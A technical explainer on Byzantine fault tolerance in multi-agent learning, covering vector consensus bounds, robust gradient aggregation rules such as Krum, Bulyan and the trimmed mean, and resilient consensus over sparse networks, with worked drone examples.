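Learning agents usually need to agree on more than one number. A position on a map has two coordinates, and a policy may have millions of parameters. If the agents agree on the list of reports and then take the median of each coordinate separately, the result may be unlike anything an honest agent would propose.

Suppose three honest drones estimate the probability that the boat is in each of three sectors. The first is certain of sector 1, the second of sector 2 and the third of sector 3, so their reports are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The median of each coordinate is 0, so the combined estimate is (0, 0, 0). It gives every sector a probability of 0, even though all three drones reported honestly.

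A stricter requirement rules this out. The agreed vector must lie in the *convex hull* of the honest vectors, which is the set of all their weighted averages, with weights that are at least zero and add up to one. For three points on a map, the hull is the triangle between them. Vaidya and Garg (2013), in *Byzantine Vector Consensus in Complete Graphs*, proved that exact agreement on such a vector, with known message delays and no signatures, is possible in d dimensions if and only if

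n ≥ max(3f + 1, (d + 1)f + 1).

The 3f + 1 term is the familiar condition for agreement, and the other term comes from geometry. Suppose d = 2 and the proposals of three drones, one of which may be an adversary, form a triangle. If drone 1 is the adversary, the agreed point must lie on the side between the proposals of drones 2 and 3. Since any of the three could be the adversary, the point would have to lie on all three sides, which is impossible. In three dimensions, the proposals of four drones form a pyramid with four triangular faces, and no point lies on all four. In general, d + 1 agents are too few to tolerate one adversary, and placing f agents at each corner shows that (d + 1)f agents are too few to tolerate f adversaries.

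One more agent is enough, because n is then larger than (d + 1)f. Each possible group of n − f agents in the agreed list leaves out f agents, so any d + 1 groups together leave out at most (d + 1)f. At least one agent therefore belongs to all d + 1 groups, and their hulls share a point. Helly's theorem states that if every d + 1 of a finite collection of convex sets in d dimensions share a point, then all of them do, so all the groups' hulls share a point. The agents use a fixed rule to choose one such point. At least one group contains only honest agents, so the chosen point lies in the honest hull.

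Seven drones, two of them adversarial, are just enough to agree in this way on a position on a map. If they also have to agree on an altitude, they need nine. To agree on a policy with a million parameters, a team with one adversary would need 1,000,002 agents. Signatures would remove the 3f + 1 term but not the geometric one, because the adversary in the triangle example sends an ordinary proposal. In one dimension, the geometric term is 2f + 1, the majority condition.

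If delays have no limit, the agents can't guarantee exact agreement, but they can bring their vectors as close together as they like. Mendes and Herlihy (2013), in *Multidimensional Approximate Agreement in Byzantine Asynchronous Systems*, and Vaidya and Garg showed that this requires at least (d + 2)f + 1 agents. The extra f is needed because an agent can wait for only n − f vectors, and those alone must satisfy the geometric condition.

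The huge numbers come from the hull requirement, and a team can agree exactly without it. With two adversaries, seven drones can obtain identical lists of million-parameter policies and take the same coordinate-by-coordinate median, since n > 3f is enough for agreement on any kind of value. Each parameter then lies within the honest range, but the small distortions that Figura and colleagues warn about can still add up. If each of a million parameters is off by at most 0.01, the Euclidean distance can reach 0.01 × √1,000,000 = 10.

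Learning methods are usually designed to limit this kind of error rather than eliminate it. A point in the hull isn't necessarily a good update, since the hull includes the most extreme honest gradient, which may be mostly noise. Training depends more on the update being close to the average of the honest gradients, and a team can bound its distance from that average without adding an agent for every parameter.

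## How many adversaries can shared training survive?

In each round of shared training, agents send gradients to a server, which combines them into one policy update. Training may take thousands of rounds. Because the server alone computes the update, the agents don't have to agree with one another, so the majority condition n > 2f can be enough. Whether it is depends on how the server combines the gradients and how much the honest gradients differ.

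If the server uses a plain or weighted average, a single adversary can set the update to any value it wants, as Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) prove in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*. Suppose six honest drones report 1 for a parameter and the adversary wants the average of all seven reports to be −5. It sends −41, since (6 − 41)/7 = −5. It can do the same for every other parameter in the same message. The adversary has to know the honest gradients to calculate what to send, and the Byzantine model assumes that it does.

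A better rule keeps the update close to the average of the honest gradients. Allouah and colleagues measure this closeness with a *robustness coefficient*, κ. For every group of n − f agents that might be the honest ones, the squared distance between the rule's output and the group's average gradient must be at most κ times the group's variance, which is the mean squared distance of its gradients from that average. The smallest possible κ is f/(n − 2f). For seven drones, that is 0.2 with one adversary, 0.67 with two and 3 with three.

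The earlier example with reports of 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1 shows why κ can't be lower. The output had to be 0, although the honest reports could have been 0, 1 and 1. In that case the squared error is (2/3)² = 4/9, twice the variance of 2/9, which matches f/(n − 2f) = 2. The formula doesn't contain the number of parameters, but the variance usually grows with that number.

### Trimming each parameter separately

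*Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) analyses two rules that treat each parameter as a separate list of n numbers. The *coordinate-wise median* takes the middle of each list, which stays within the honest range when n > 2f. The *trimmed mean* removes a fixed number of values from each end and averages the rest. If it removes f from each end, n − 2f values remain, so it also needs n > 2f.

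Suppose five honest drones report 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 for one parameter, and two adversaries report −50. The trimmed mean removes the two false values from the bottom of the list and 1.1 and 1.2 from the top. It averages the other three to get 0.9, while the average of all five honest values is 1.0. The adversaries could choose either end of the list, so the server has to trim both ends and be able to lose f honest values along with f false ones.

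Adversaries can get a false value past the trimming by making it moderate. But at most f − 1 other adversaries exist, so at least one of the f values removed above it is honest, as is at least one of the f values removed below it. Any false value that survives therefore lies within the range of the honest values.

The server needs to know f, or at least an upper limit on it, to decide how much to trim. The median doesn't require either, but its proof assumes that the gradients aren't too skewed, and its error guarantee is weaker when each agent has little data. Both the trimmed mean and the median work on each coordinate separately, so they can produce a mixture unlike any honest gradient.

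### Choosing one agent's gradient

Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues introduced, avoids such mixtures by selecting one agent's whole gradient. Two adversaries can defeat the obvious selection rule, which is to pick the gradient with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. Suppose five honest gradients are all close to 0, one adversary sends 600 and the other sends 100, which is the average of all seven. The total for an honest gradient is about 600² + 100² = 370,000. For the adversary at 100 it is about 5 × 100² + 500² = 300,000, so the server picks that adversary. The adversary at 600 has no chance of being picked, but it moves the average towards its partner.

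Krum scores each gradient by the sum of its squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, three in this example, so distant gradients don't affect the score. It then picks the gradient with the lowest score. The honest gradients now score about 0, and the adversary's gradient at 100 scores 30,000.

Krum's guarantee requires n > 2f + 2, two more agents than the median needs. Krum scores each agent by its distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours and ignores the other f + 1 agents. When Krum scores an honest agent, at least one of the ignored agents is also honest, because there are only f adversaries. That ignored agent is at least as far away as every neighbour, so an adversary among the neighbours is no farther away than some honest agent, which limits how much it can distort the score. The neighbours must also include an honest agent, so there must be at least f + 1 of them.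 The agent itself, the f + 1 ignored agents and at least f + 1 neighbours add up to a minimum of 2f + 3 agents.

A server could instead examine every group of n − f gradients and choose the most compact group. With 40 agents and f = 10, it would have to compare more than 847 million groups. Krum computes only the 780 distances between pairs of gradients.

The need for two additional agents appears to come from the original rule and its proof, because *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) proves a guarantee for n > 2f after a small change to the rule. The changed rule discards only the f most distant gradients when it computes a score. The chosen gradient's neighbourhood and the honest group then each have n − f members, so they share at least n − 2f, as in the quorum argument. The paper proves that κ is at most 6(1 + f/(n − 2f)). For seven drones with two adversaries, this bound is 10, while the best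 possible value is 0.67.

Part of that gap comes from relying on a single agent, whose gradient carries all its noise. Multi-Krum instead averages the q gradients with the lowest scores. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) shows that the output of a slightly modified version differs from the honest average by at most a multiple of the largest distance between two honest gradients. With seven drones and two adversaries, the multiple is 2.29 for q = 1 and 0.92 for q = 5. Practitioners already preferred Multi-Krum for its results, but Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, describe their proof of its robustness as the first. Their bounds for Multi-Krum are never worse than their bounds for Krum and are better in realistic cases.

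Blanchard and colleagues' guarantee also requires the honest gradients to be fairly precise. With seven drones, the true gradient must be more than 4.2 times as long as the typical error in an honest drone's estimate to tolerate one adversary, and more than 7.3 times as long to tolerate two. If the error in the gradient from one flight is as large as the true gradient, each drone must average more than 54 flights per round to tolerate two adversaries. The true gradient shrinks towards zero near an optimum, so for any fixed number of flights, the guarantee stops holding before training reaches the optimum.

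### A large change in one parameter

Krum compares gradients by the total distance between them. Two honest gradients that differ by 0.01 in each of a million parameters are 10 apart, so an adversary can copy an honest gradient and change one parameter by 10, a thousand times the normal difference, without looking more distant than an honest agent. *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2018) describes this weakness and proposes a rule called Bulyan to limit it.

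Bulyan runs Krum repeatedly and moves the selected gradient to a shortlist each time. Then, for each parameter, it averages the shortlisted values closest to their median. An adversary therefore has to pass one test on its whole gradient and another on each parameter.

This takes at least 4f + 3 agents. The shortlist needs 2f + 1 gradients so that most of them are honest. When Krum makes its last selection, 2f gradients are already on the shortlist, and Krum still needs 2f + 3 others to choose from. Seven drones are just enough for f = 1. Krum chooses from seven gradients, then six, then five, and the server takes the median of the three selected.

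This count uses the version in *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021), which runs Krum n − 2f − 2 times. In the original description, Krum runs n − 2f times. In the smallest permitted team, that would leave only 2f + 1 candidates for the last selection, too few for Krum's guarantee to hold. The original experiments used 30 honest agents and 9 adversaries, exactly the 39 agents the condition requires for f = 9.

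### Averaging before taking the median

A server with many agents can reduce noise by averaging gradients in small batches before it looks for outliers. *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Chen, Su and Xu, 2017) divides the gradients into batches, averages each batch and then takes the *geometric median* of the averages, which is the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. One remote point affects the geometric median much less than it affects the mean, which minimizes the total squared distance.

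If 40 drones are split into eight batches of five, averaging the five independent gradients in a batch cuts their typical error by a factor of √5, or about 2.2. But one adversary can spoil its whole batch, so three adversaries may spoil three of the eight averages. The spoiled batches must stay in the minority, and there can't be more batches than agents. Together, these limits require 2(1 + e)f ≤ n, where f is the number of adversaries, n is the number of agents, and e is any fixed positive number, however small.

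The e is there because the geometric median becomes less reliable as the spoiled share approaches one half. A lemma that Cao and Lai use in *MMPG* gives the exact dependence. If all but a share b of the points lie within a distance r of the true gradient, the geometric median lies within

r × 2(1 − b)/(1 − 2b)

of it. The multiplier is 3 when b is 25%, 6 at 40% and 51 at 49%.

In return, the guarantee covers an attacker that takes over a different set of f agents in every round. Chen and colleagues assume that the server knows f and that corrupted agents report false gradients without changing the stored data.

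| Rule | Condition | What the agents are needed for | Largest f for n = 7 | Largest f for n = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | f = 0 | One false report sets the result | 0 | 0 |
| Coordinate-wise median | n > 2f | Honest values on both sides of the middle | 3 | 19 |
| Trimmed mean | n > 2f | Up to f honest values lost along with f false ones | 3 | 19 |
| Median of means | n ≥ 2(1 + e)f | Enough batches to outnumber the spoiled ones | 3 | 19 |
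| Krum | n > 2f + 2 | An honest neighbour and a more distant honest agent | 2 | 18 |
| Bulyan | n ≥ 4f + 3 | A shortlist of 2f + 1, with 2f + 3 candidates for the last place | 1 | 9 |

The rules at the bottom of the table have other advantages. Bulyan has a much lower limit on f in exchange for closer control over each parameter.

### Errors below the limit

A team that meets one of these conditions can still learn badly, because the error starts to grow with the first adversary. Yin and colleagues prove a lower limit on it for strongly convex problems, which have a single optimum and a loss that curves upwards in every direction. If each of n agents has s data points, no algorithm can guarantee an error smaller than a constant times

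f/(n√s) + 1/√(ns) = (1/√(ns)) × (1 + f/√n).

The first factor on the right is the usual error for a data set of that size, and the bracket is the penalty for tolerating adversaries. For 40 agents, the penalty is about 1.3 with two adversaries, 2.6 with ten and 4.0 with nineteen. These ratios are rough because the formula leaves out constants, but they don't jump suddenly at the halfway point. The penalty reaches 2 when f equals √n, which is between six and seven adversaries out of 40.

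Adding agents reduces the error only up to a point if the share of adversaries stays the same. With 5% adversaries, and with errors measured in units of 1/√s, the formula gives an error of 0.21 for 40 agents, 0.10 for 400 and 0.066 for 4,000. The error never falls below 0.05, however many agents are added. To reduce it further, each honest agent has to collect more data.

The trimmed mean achieves this rate, apart from logarithmic factors and the dependence on the number of parameters. The median has an extra error of order 1/s, which is negligible when each agent has at least as many data points as there are agents. Chen and colleagues prove a weaker bound for the median of means, in which the error from adversaries grows with the square root of their share. If 5% of agents are adversaries, that square root is 0.22, more than four times their share.

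Yin and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with the data divided among 40 machines. Two of the machines (5%) acted as adversaries. Their labels were changed so that a 0 became a 9, a 1 became an 8, and so on, but they computed their gradients correctly from this data, so they sent no extreme values. With plain averaging, the two adversaries reduced accuracy from 88.0% to 76.8%. The median brought it back to 87.2% and the trimmed mean to 86.9%. This was a mild test, because both rules are designed to tolerate adversaries on almost half the machines.

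### When honest agents disagree

So far, the honest agents have drawn their data from the same source, and their gradients differ only by chance. In a real fleet, one drone may train over cliffs and another over a harbour, so their gradients differ however much data they collect. Allouah and colleagues describe this disagreement with two numbers, G and B. At every possible setting of the parameters, the variance of the honest gradients must be at most

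G² + B² × (length of the average honest gradient)².

G limits the disagreement that remains where the average gradient is zero. B limits how fast disagreement may grow as the average gradient gets longer. Suppose one drone's loss is θ²/2, where θ is a single parameter, and another's doesn't depend on θ. Their gradients are θ and 0, so the average is θ/2 and the variance is θ²/4. The variance is always the square of the average, so G = 0 and B = 1. No fixed limit on the variance would hold, because θ can be arbitrarily large.

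Earlier theory set B to zero and found a breakdown point of one half. Allouah and colleagues prove that, when G is positive, the breakdown point is

1/(2 + B²).

No algorithm can guarantee a finite error at or above this share of adversaries. Below it, the guaranteed error is at least a constant times G² × f/(n − (2 + B²)f).

| B | Breakdown point | Condition | Error factor for n = 7: f = 1 | f = 2 | f = 3 |
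|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | n > 2f | 0.2 | 0.67 | 3 |
| 1 | 1/3 | n > 3f | 0.25 | 2 | No guarantee |
| 2 | 1/6 | n > 6f | 1 | No guarantee | No guarantee |

When B = 1, the condition happens to match the one for agreement without signatures, but it doesn't arise from conflicting messages, because every agent reports to the same server.

The proof is a version of the two-worlds argument in which some honest agents have almost flat losses. Suppose there are seven drones, two of which may be adversaries. Two drones have a loss that pulls the policy towards a distant point z, and two have an equally strong loss that pulls it towards 0. The other three also pull it towards 0, but so weakly that their gradients are close to zero. Either of the two strong pairs could be the adversaries. If the pair pulling towards z is adversarial, the right answer is 0. If the pair pulling towards 0 is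 adversarial, the pair pulling towards z outweighs the three weak drones, and the right answer is close to z. The server can't tell which pair is adversarial, so its answer must be far off in at least one case.

This counts as a failure only if the honest drones in both cases satisfy the limit set by B. When the middle group's gradients are almost zero, f of the n − f honest agents have a gradient of some length a and the others have roughly none. Their average is a × f/(n − f), and dividing their variance by the square of that average gives (n − 2f)/f. The construction is therefore allowed when B² is at least (n − 2f)/f, or equivalently when f/n ≥ 1/(2 + B²). If two of seven drones are adversaries, B² must be at least 1.5. The designer can then bring the middle group's gradients as close to zero as necessary and move z as far away as desired.

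B can be large in ordinary problems. For convex losses, Allouah and colleagues show that the limit holds with B² = 2L/μ − 1, where L is the largest curvature of any honest agent's loss and μ is the smallest curvature of the average loss. If L is ten times μ, then B² = 19, and the guarantee holds only if fewer than 1 in 21 agents are adversaries. The formula gives an upper estimate, so the true B may be smaller.

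No known method quite reaches the breakdown point. Gradient descent with a robust rule converges if κB² < 1, and with the best possible κ this condition would give exactly the breakdown point, 1/(2 + B²). Existing rules have a larger κ. Nearest neighbour mixing, in which the server first replaces each gradient with the average of its nearest neighbours, brings their κ within a constant factor of the best. The error is then of the best possible order, but the share of adversaries these rules can tolerate is still below the breakdown point.

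In an experiment on MNIST, Allouah and colleagues gave each of ten honest agents images of only one digit and added between one and nine adversaries, which reversed their gradients. The server combined nearest neighbour mixing with the trimmed mean, the median, Krum or the geometric median. All four combinations failed to converge once adversaries made up more than a quarter of the team, which happened when their number rose from three (23%) to four (29%). The result fits a breakdown point below one half, but the failure of four rules against one attack doesn't prove that every algorithm would fail. On a regression task in which each of seven honest agents held a single data point, the trimmed mean with mixing tolerated three adversaries, or 30% of the team, under four attacks. The share of adversaries that a method can tolerate evidently depends on the task as well as on how much the agents'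 data differ.

### Policy gradients

Reinforcement learning makes the gradients harder to compare. Agents collect data by following the current policy, so the data change whenever the policy does, and even honest agents' estimates vary widely between flights. Fan, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Fault-Tolerant Federated Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantee*, handle both problems in a *federated* setting, where agents share gradients but not their flight records. They prove that training converges if fewer than half the agents are adversaries.

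Their filter assumes that every honest gradient lies within a known distance σ of the true gradient, so any two honest gradients are at most 2σ apart. The server lists the gradients that lie within 2σ of more than half of all gradients and finds the one closest to the list's average. It then discards every gradient more than 2σ from that one and averages the rest. According to Fan and colleagues, the filter never discards an honest gradient, and any false gradient that survives is at most 3σ from the true gradient. The server first tries a smaller distance, which shrinks as agents average more flights, and uses 2σ if too few gradients pass.

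The guarantee is convergence to a stationary point, where the gradient is close to zero, which need not be the best policy. Apart from constants, the number of flights each agent needs, compared with training alone, is

1/n^(2/3) + (f/n)^(4/3).

For ten honest agents this is 0.22. If three of the ten are adversaries, it rises to 0.42, so each honest agent still gains from joining. The second term exceeds the first when f is greater than √n. At f = √n, the penalty of Yin and colleagues and the penalty 1 + f²/n that Ganesh and colleagues found for globally convergent training both reach 2.

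Fan and colleagues tested teams of ten with three adversaries on three simulated control tasks. Some adversaries sent random numbers, some acted at random while training, and some reversed their gradients and multiplied them by 2.5. In the task of making a two-legged robot run, unprotected teams did worse than a single agent, and random actions stopped them from learning at all. The protected team did about as well as ten honest agents. They also designed colluding adversaries that knew the filter and tried to stay just inside its 3σ limit, which slowed learning slightly. None of the tests had more than 30% adversaries, well below the proven limit.

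That limit applies to identical agents working in separate copies of the same environment (B = 0). Fan and colleagues leave agents with different environments to future work. Their server also collects some flights of its own. This trusted data could in principle help test the agents' claims, but the algorithm uses it only to refine the policy after filtering.

Cao and Lai use the geometric median instead of a filter, again assuming that fewer than half the agents are adversarial, and prove convergence towards a stationary point. Some error remains no matter how long training runs, and it grows with the multiplier for the geometric median. They tested five agents, two of them attackers (40%), on a task in which each agent has to reach its own landmark. The attackers sent either reversed or random gradients. Ordinary policy gradients failed, while the median-based method kept improving the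 team's reward. Cao and Lai cite only one earlier Byzantine-robust method for reinforcement learning, from *Byzantine-Robust Online and Offline Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022). Instead of policy gradients, it uses value iteration, which repeatedly updates estimates of future reward.

The proof fits the experiment poorly. It treats each honest agent's gradient, multiplied by the number of agents, as an estimate of the whole team's gradient. That is reasonable if all the agents have nearly the same goal, but agents with different landmarks can have quite different gradients, and their disagreement would add to the residual error.

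Cao and Lai's agents share one environment, unlike those of Fan and colleagues, but the attackers falsify only the gradients they send. The theorem doesn't cover an attacker that also blocks another agent's path to its landmark. The honest agents would then accurately report gradients from disrupted flights, and no aggregation rule could recover what they would have learned from undisrupted ones.

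## What changes when agents hear only their neighbours?

Without a server, each agent has to combine reports itself, and it may hear from only a few teammates. A drone, for example, receives messages only from drones within radio range. An honest majority in the whole team doesn't guarantee an honest majority among each drone's neighbours, so how many adversaries the team can tolerate depends on how the agents are linked and where the adversaries are in the network.

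### Two adversaries at a bottleneck

Picture twelve drones in three clusters:

three drones in a bay – two relay drones at its mouth – seven drones at sea

The bay drones hear one another and both relays, and the sea drones hear one another and both relays, but no message passes directly between bay and sea. If the relays are the only adversaries, ten of the twelve drones are honest, which easily satisfies n > 3f. But each bay drone hears only four others, and two of those are the relays. The relays can claim that every sea drone places the boat at 40 km when the real figure is 10 km, and the bay drones can't check. Signatures would expose the invented reports, but the relays could still withhold the real ones.

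If only one relay is an adversary, the bay drones receive two conflicting accounts and can't tell which is true. With five relays, two of them adversaries, the drones receive three matching true accounts and can follow the majority. The general condition depends on the network's *connectivity*, the smallest number of agents whose removal would split it. If adversaries must send the same message to all their neighbours, the honest agents can agree despite f adversaries when the connectivity is at least 2f + 1, but a connectivity of 2f is too low.

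LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues point out in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks* (2013) that connectivity-based methods tend to need a lot of computation and require agents to know about routes beyond their own neighbours. They looked for a rule that a drone could follow knowing only what its neighbours send.

A *whole-team limit* allows at most f adversaries in the entire network, while a *neighbourhood limit* allows at most f among the neighbours of any honest agent. In a fleet of 100 drones spread along a coast, a neighbourhood limit of one might permit ten adversaries, as long as no honest drone hears two of them. A team that meets a whole-team limit of f also meets a neighbourhood limit of f, so a guarantee for the neighbourhood limit covers both.

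### Trimming around one's own value

The rule of LeBlanc and colleagues has three steps, which every honest agent repeats each round:

1. Collect the neighbours' values.
2. Discard the f highest of those above its own value, or all of them if there are fewer than f. Do the same with the lowest of those below.
3. Average what remains together with its own value. The weights may differ, as long as none is too close to zero.

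Suppose f = 2 and a drone places the boat at 10 km. Its neighbours report 9, 11, 12, 13, 600 and 600. Five reports are above 10, so the drone discards the two highest, the 600s. Only one is below 10, so it discards that too. It then averages 10, 11, 12 and 13 and updates its estimate to 11.5 km. A plain average of all seven values would be about 179 km. An ordinary trimmed mean, which removes two values from each end of the full list, would discard the drone's own 10, the one value it knows to be honest.

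If the two liars report 12.5 instead, the drone discards 13 and one of the false reports. It keeps the other false report only because an honest report is higher. As with the server's trimmed mean, a false value survives only if it lies within the range of honest values, so the honest drones' values never leave their starting range. This holds in any network that stays within the limit on adversaries.

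In a simulation with 14 agents, LeBlanc and colleagues made the best-connected agent an adversary. With plain averaging, it pulled the others outside their initial range and kept them from agreeing. Trimming prevented both, though the adversary could still have drawn everyone to a value of its choice within the range by repeating that value forever. Trimming also worked when about half the links failed in nine rounds out of ten, but agreement took longer.

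### Honest agents that never agree

Trimming can keep honest agents from agreeing even when there is no adversary. For example, eight honest drones form two groups of four, and each drone hears the other three in its own group and two in the other group. The first group places the boat at 10 km, the second places it at 20 km, and every drone uses f = 2. A drone at 10 hears 10, 10, 10, 20 and 20, so it discards both 20s and stays at 10. The drones at 20 likewise discard both 10s and stay at 20. The network's connectivity is 5, which would be enough to handle two adversaries if the drones could use routes through the whole network.

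The drones are stuck because none has more than two neighbours in the other group. LeBlanc and colleagues define *r-robustness* to rule this out. A network is r-robust if, for any two separate non-empty groups of agents, at least one group has a member with r or more neighbours outside that group. The eight drones' network is 2-robust but not 3-robust. If one drone at 10 had heard a third drone at 20, it would have kept one report of 20 and begun to move.

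If each honest drone has at most f adversarial neighbours, (2f + 1)-robustness is enough for the honest drones to reach agreement. Suppose instead that some honest drones stayed near the highest honest value and others near the lowest. By robustness, at least one of these two groups has a member with at least 2f + 1 neighbours outside its group. If that drone is in the high group, at most f of those neighbours are adversaries, so at least f + 1 are honest drones with lower values. The rule discards at most f lower values, so at least one honest lower value remains and moves the drone's value down. The same argument applies to the low group, with the direction reversed. Each move covers at least a fixed share of the gap, so one group eventually empties, which contradicts the assumption that the groups stayed apart.

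The condition therefore allows for f liars, f honest reports that the rule may discard, and one honest report that gets through. Requiring only 2f-robustness would not be enough. With f = 1, a drone might hear only two neighbours, one of them an adversary. If the adversary repeats the drone's own value, the honest report is the only one that differs, so the drone discards it and never changes its value. LeBlanc and colleagues construct a 2-robust network of ten agents in which one such drone stays at the lowest value and another at the highest, although no honest agent has more than one adversarial neighbour.

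### What this requires of a fully connected team

If every drone hears every other, the neighbourhood limit and the whole-team limit are the same. The smaller of any two separate groups contains at most half the team, so each of its members has at least n/2 neighbours outside it, rounded up. Splitting the team as evenly as possible shows that no larger number works. A complete network is therefore r-robust for r up to n/2, rounded up, and for (2f + 1)-robustness this means

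n/2 > 2f, or n ≥ 4f + 1.

By this test, seven drones can tolerate one adversary and would need two more members to tolerate two.

But 4f + 1 is only a sufficient number. Many teams that fail the test can still agree, because the test doesn't use everything known about the adversaries. An adversary that can send different values to different neighbours can send the high group's value back to the high group and the low group's value back to the low group. Its links then carry no useful information between the groups, so the links among honest agents must be enough to bring the groups together. LeBlanc and colleagues show that, under either limit, trimming works against such adversaries if and only if the network of honest agents is (f + 1)-robust. In a complete network, the n − f honest agents satisfy this when (n − f)/2 > f, which gives n > 3f.

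Adversaries that must send everyone the same value, as they might over a radio broadcast, can do less harm, but they can still cause trouble by occupying important positions. In one 3-robust example, only two agents in two opposing groups have three neighbours outside their own group. If those two are adversaries and keep their values fixed, no honest agent in either group changes its value. To prevent this when the whole team contains at most f adversaries, the network must be *(f + 1, f + 1)-robust*. This means that for any two separate groups, either every member of one group has at least f + 1 neighbours outside it, or at least f + 1 agents across the two groups have that many neighbours outside their own group. The f adversaries can't fill all of those positions. This condition is also exact, and in a complete network it gives n > 2f.

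| Adversaries | Condition for trimming to work | Status | Complete network | Largest f for n = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to f per neighbourhood, who may send different values | Whole network is (2f + 1)-robust | Sufficient | n ≥ 4f + 1 | 1 |
| Up to f per neighbourhood, who may send different values | Honest network is (f + 1)-robust | Necessary and sufficient | n ≥ 3f + 1 | 2 |
| Up to f in the whole team, who send everyone the same value | Whole network is (f + 1, f + 1)-robust | Necessary and sufficient | n ≥ 2f + 1 | 3 |

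The familiar two-thirds and majority conditions thus reappear, and again the difference is whether a liar can tell different stories.

In a sparse network, the designer can apply the (2f + 1) test without knowing which agents are adversaries, because removing up to f adversarial neighbours from each honest agent leaves an honest network that is still (f + 1)-robust, wherever the adversaries are. *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches for Analyzing the Resilience of Networked Control Systems* (2022) presents a trade-off in which the rule takes little computation but needs more links than connectivity requires. The survey adds that the team can then tolerate up to f adversaries in each agent's neighbourhood, rather than only f in the whole team, without further requirements.

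Checking whether a network is robust is hard, because the definition covers every pair of separate groups. Ten agents have 28,501 such pairs, and forty have about 6 × 10¹⁸. Building a robust network is much easier. Five fully connected drones form a 3-robust network, and LeBlanc and colleagues prove that it stays 3-robust if each newcomer listens to any three existing members. A fleet can therefore grow to any size and still tolerate one adversary in each agent's neighbourhood.

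### Learning from neighbours

The resilient method of Figura and colleagues applies these conditions to reinforcement learning. It is an *actor-critic* method, in which each agent has a policy (the actor) and an estimate of future reward (the critic), which it uses to improve the policy. Each agent sees the full state and everyone's actions but only its own reward, so to work for the team, it must estimate the team's average reward and future reward by exchanging parameters with its neighbours.

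With probability one, the honest agents' estimates converge to a common bounded value if each honest agent has at most f Byzantine neighbours and the network is (2f + 1)-robust.

Trimming each parameter separately would let adversaries distort many parameters slightly. Figura and colleagues avoid this by giving all agents linear models with the same features, the quantities that describe a state. An honest agent uses the features to reduce each neighbour's parameter vector to one number, an estimate of the error that the neighbour was correcting. It trims these numbers, averages the rest and uses the result to update its own parameters. An adversary's false parameters therefore affect the update only through one number. Figura and colleagues also test a version for neural networks, but their convergence proof covers only the linear models.

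The honest agents' policies are guaranteed to end up near a local optimum only if the adversaries' policies settle. This assumption is about how the adversaries act in the environment, so trimming their messages doesn't remove the need for it.

### The average that honest agents cannot recover

Adversaries can keep a team from learning its true average reward even when they follow the assigned policy and lie only in their messages. *On the Hardness of Decentralized Multi-Agent Policy Evaluation under Byzantine Attacks* (Hairi, Fang and colleagues, 2024) studies such adversaries in a team that only has to estimate how much reward a fixed policy will earn.

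Four agents, one of which may be an adversary, appear to receive rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 at every step. If agent 1 is the adversary, the honest average is 3. If agent 4 is the adversary, the honest average is 2. In both cases, the adversary runs the algorithm correctly using its apparent reward, so agents 2 and 3 receive the same messages and must reach the same estimate of the honest average, which is wrong in at least one case. The argument works for any number of agents, even in a complete network.

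Hairi and colleagues then relax the goal to a weighted average of the honest agents' rewards, in which some honest agents can count more than others and those with weight zero don't count at all. They prove that no algorithm can guarantee positive weights for more than h − f of the h honest agents.

Four agents with apparent rewards 1, 2, 2 and 4 show why an honest agent's reward may get no weight. If agent 4 is the adversary, any weighted average of the honest rewards lies between 1 and 2. If agent 1 is the adversary, the average lies between 2 and 4. Agents 2 and 3 can't distinguish the two cases, so they must settle on 2, the only value in both ranges. When agent 4 is the adversary, an average of 2 gives agent 1 zero weight although it is honest, so only two of the three honest agents count.

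If two of seven drones are adversaries, the guarantee can cover at most three of the five honest ones. The excluded drones may be those with unusual experience, such as the only one searching among cliffs, because an unusual honest reward can look the same as a false one.

Hairi and colleagues also propose a learning method based on the trimmed mean. For models with a single parameter, they prove that the honest agents' estimates approach one another, but the shared estimate may keep drifting. They tested the method on models with 40 features, using ten agents, two of them malicious, in a task where the agents must cover a set of landmarks. The method performed best overall against three attacks. When the agents used Krum instead, they agreed closely on poor estimates, so low disagreement did not show that they had learned well.

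### Honest agents with corrupted links

Lee and Panagou (2026), in *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Multi-Agent Q-Learning*, prove that every agent's estimates converge to the optimal values with probability one. They assume that all the agents are honest and that the attacker controls only communication links, so their result doesn't contradict that of Hairi and colleagues. In each round, the attacker may alter or block messages in either direction on up to c links, and it may choose different links every time.

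The agents use Q-learning, which estimates the long-term cost of each action in each state. Trimming isn't symmetric. Drone A may discard drone B's value while B keeps A's, so A influences the team more than B does. The agents then drift towards a biased average even if every value they use is genuine.

Lee and Panagou replace trimming with redundancy. Each agent sends its value to its neighbours, which then pass it on to theirs. A receiver accepts a value only if it gets at least 3c + 1 matching copies. In the first round, c corrupted links can mislead the agents at both ends, so up to 2c agents may relay a false value. In the second round, the attacker can corrupt another c copies. At most 3c copies are false, so a value with 3c + 1 matching copies must be genuine.

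The attacker can spoil 3c copies, so there must be at least 6c + 1 for 3c + 1 genuine copies to arrive. The network must therefore be *(6c + 1, 0)-redundant*, which means that any two agents share either at least 6c + 1 neighbours or none, counting a direct link between them as one more shared neighbour. The pairs that share enough neighbours must also connect the whole team. Pairs with only a few shared neighbours are ruled out because an attacker might let a value through in one direction but not the other, which would bring back the bias.

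In a complete network, this count is n − 1 for every pair, so a team needs at least 6c + 2 members. Eight drones can withstand one corrupted link, but seven can't, even if they are all honest and fully connected. In return, a computer can check redundancy in time that grows only with the cube of the number of agents. By contrast, Lee and Panagou note that checking r-robustness is co-NP-complete, so no efficient general method is known.

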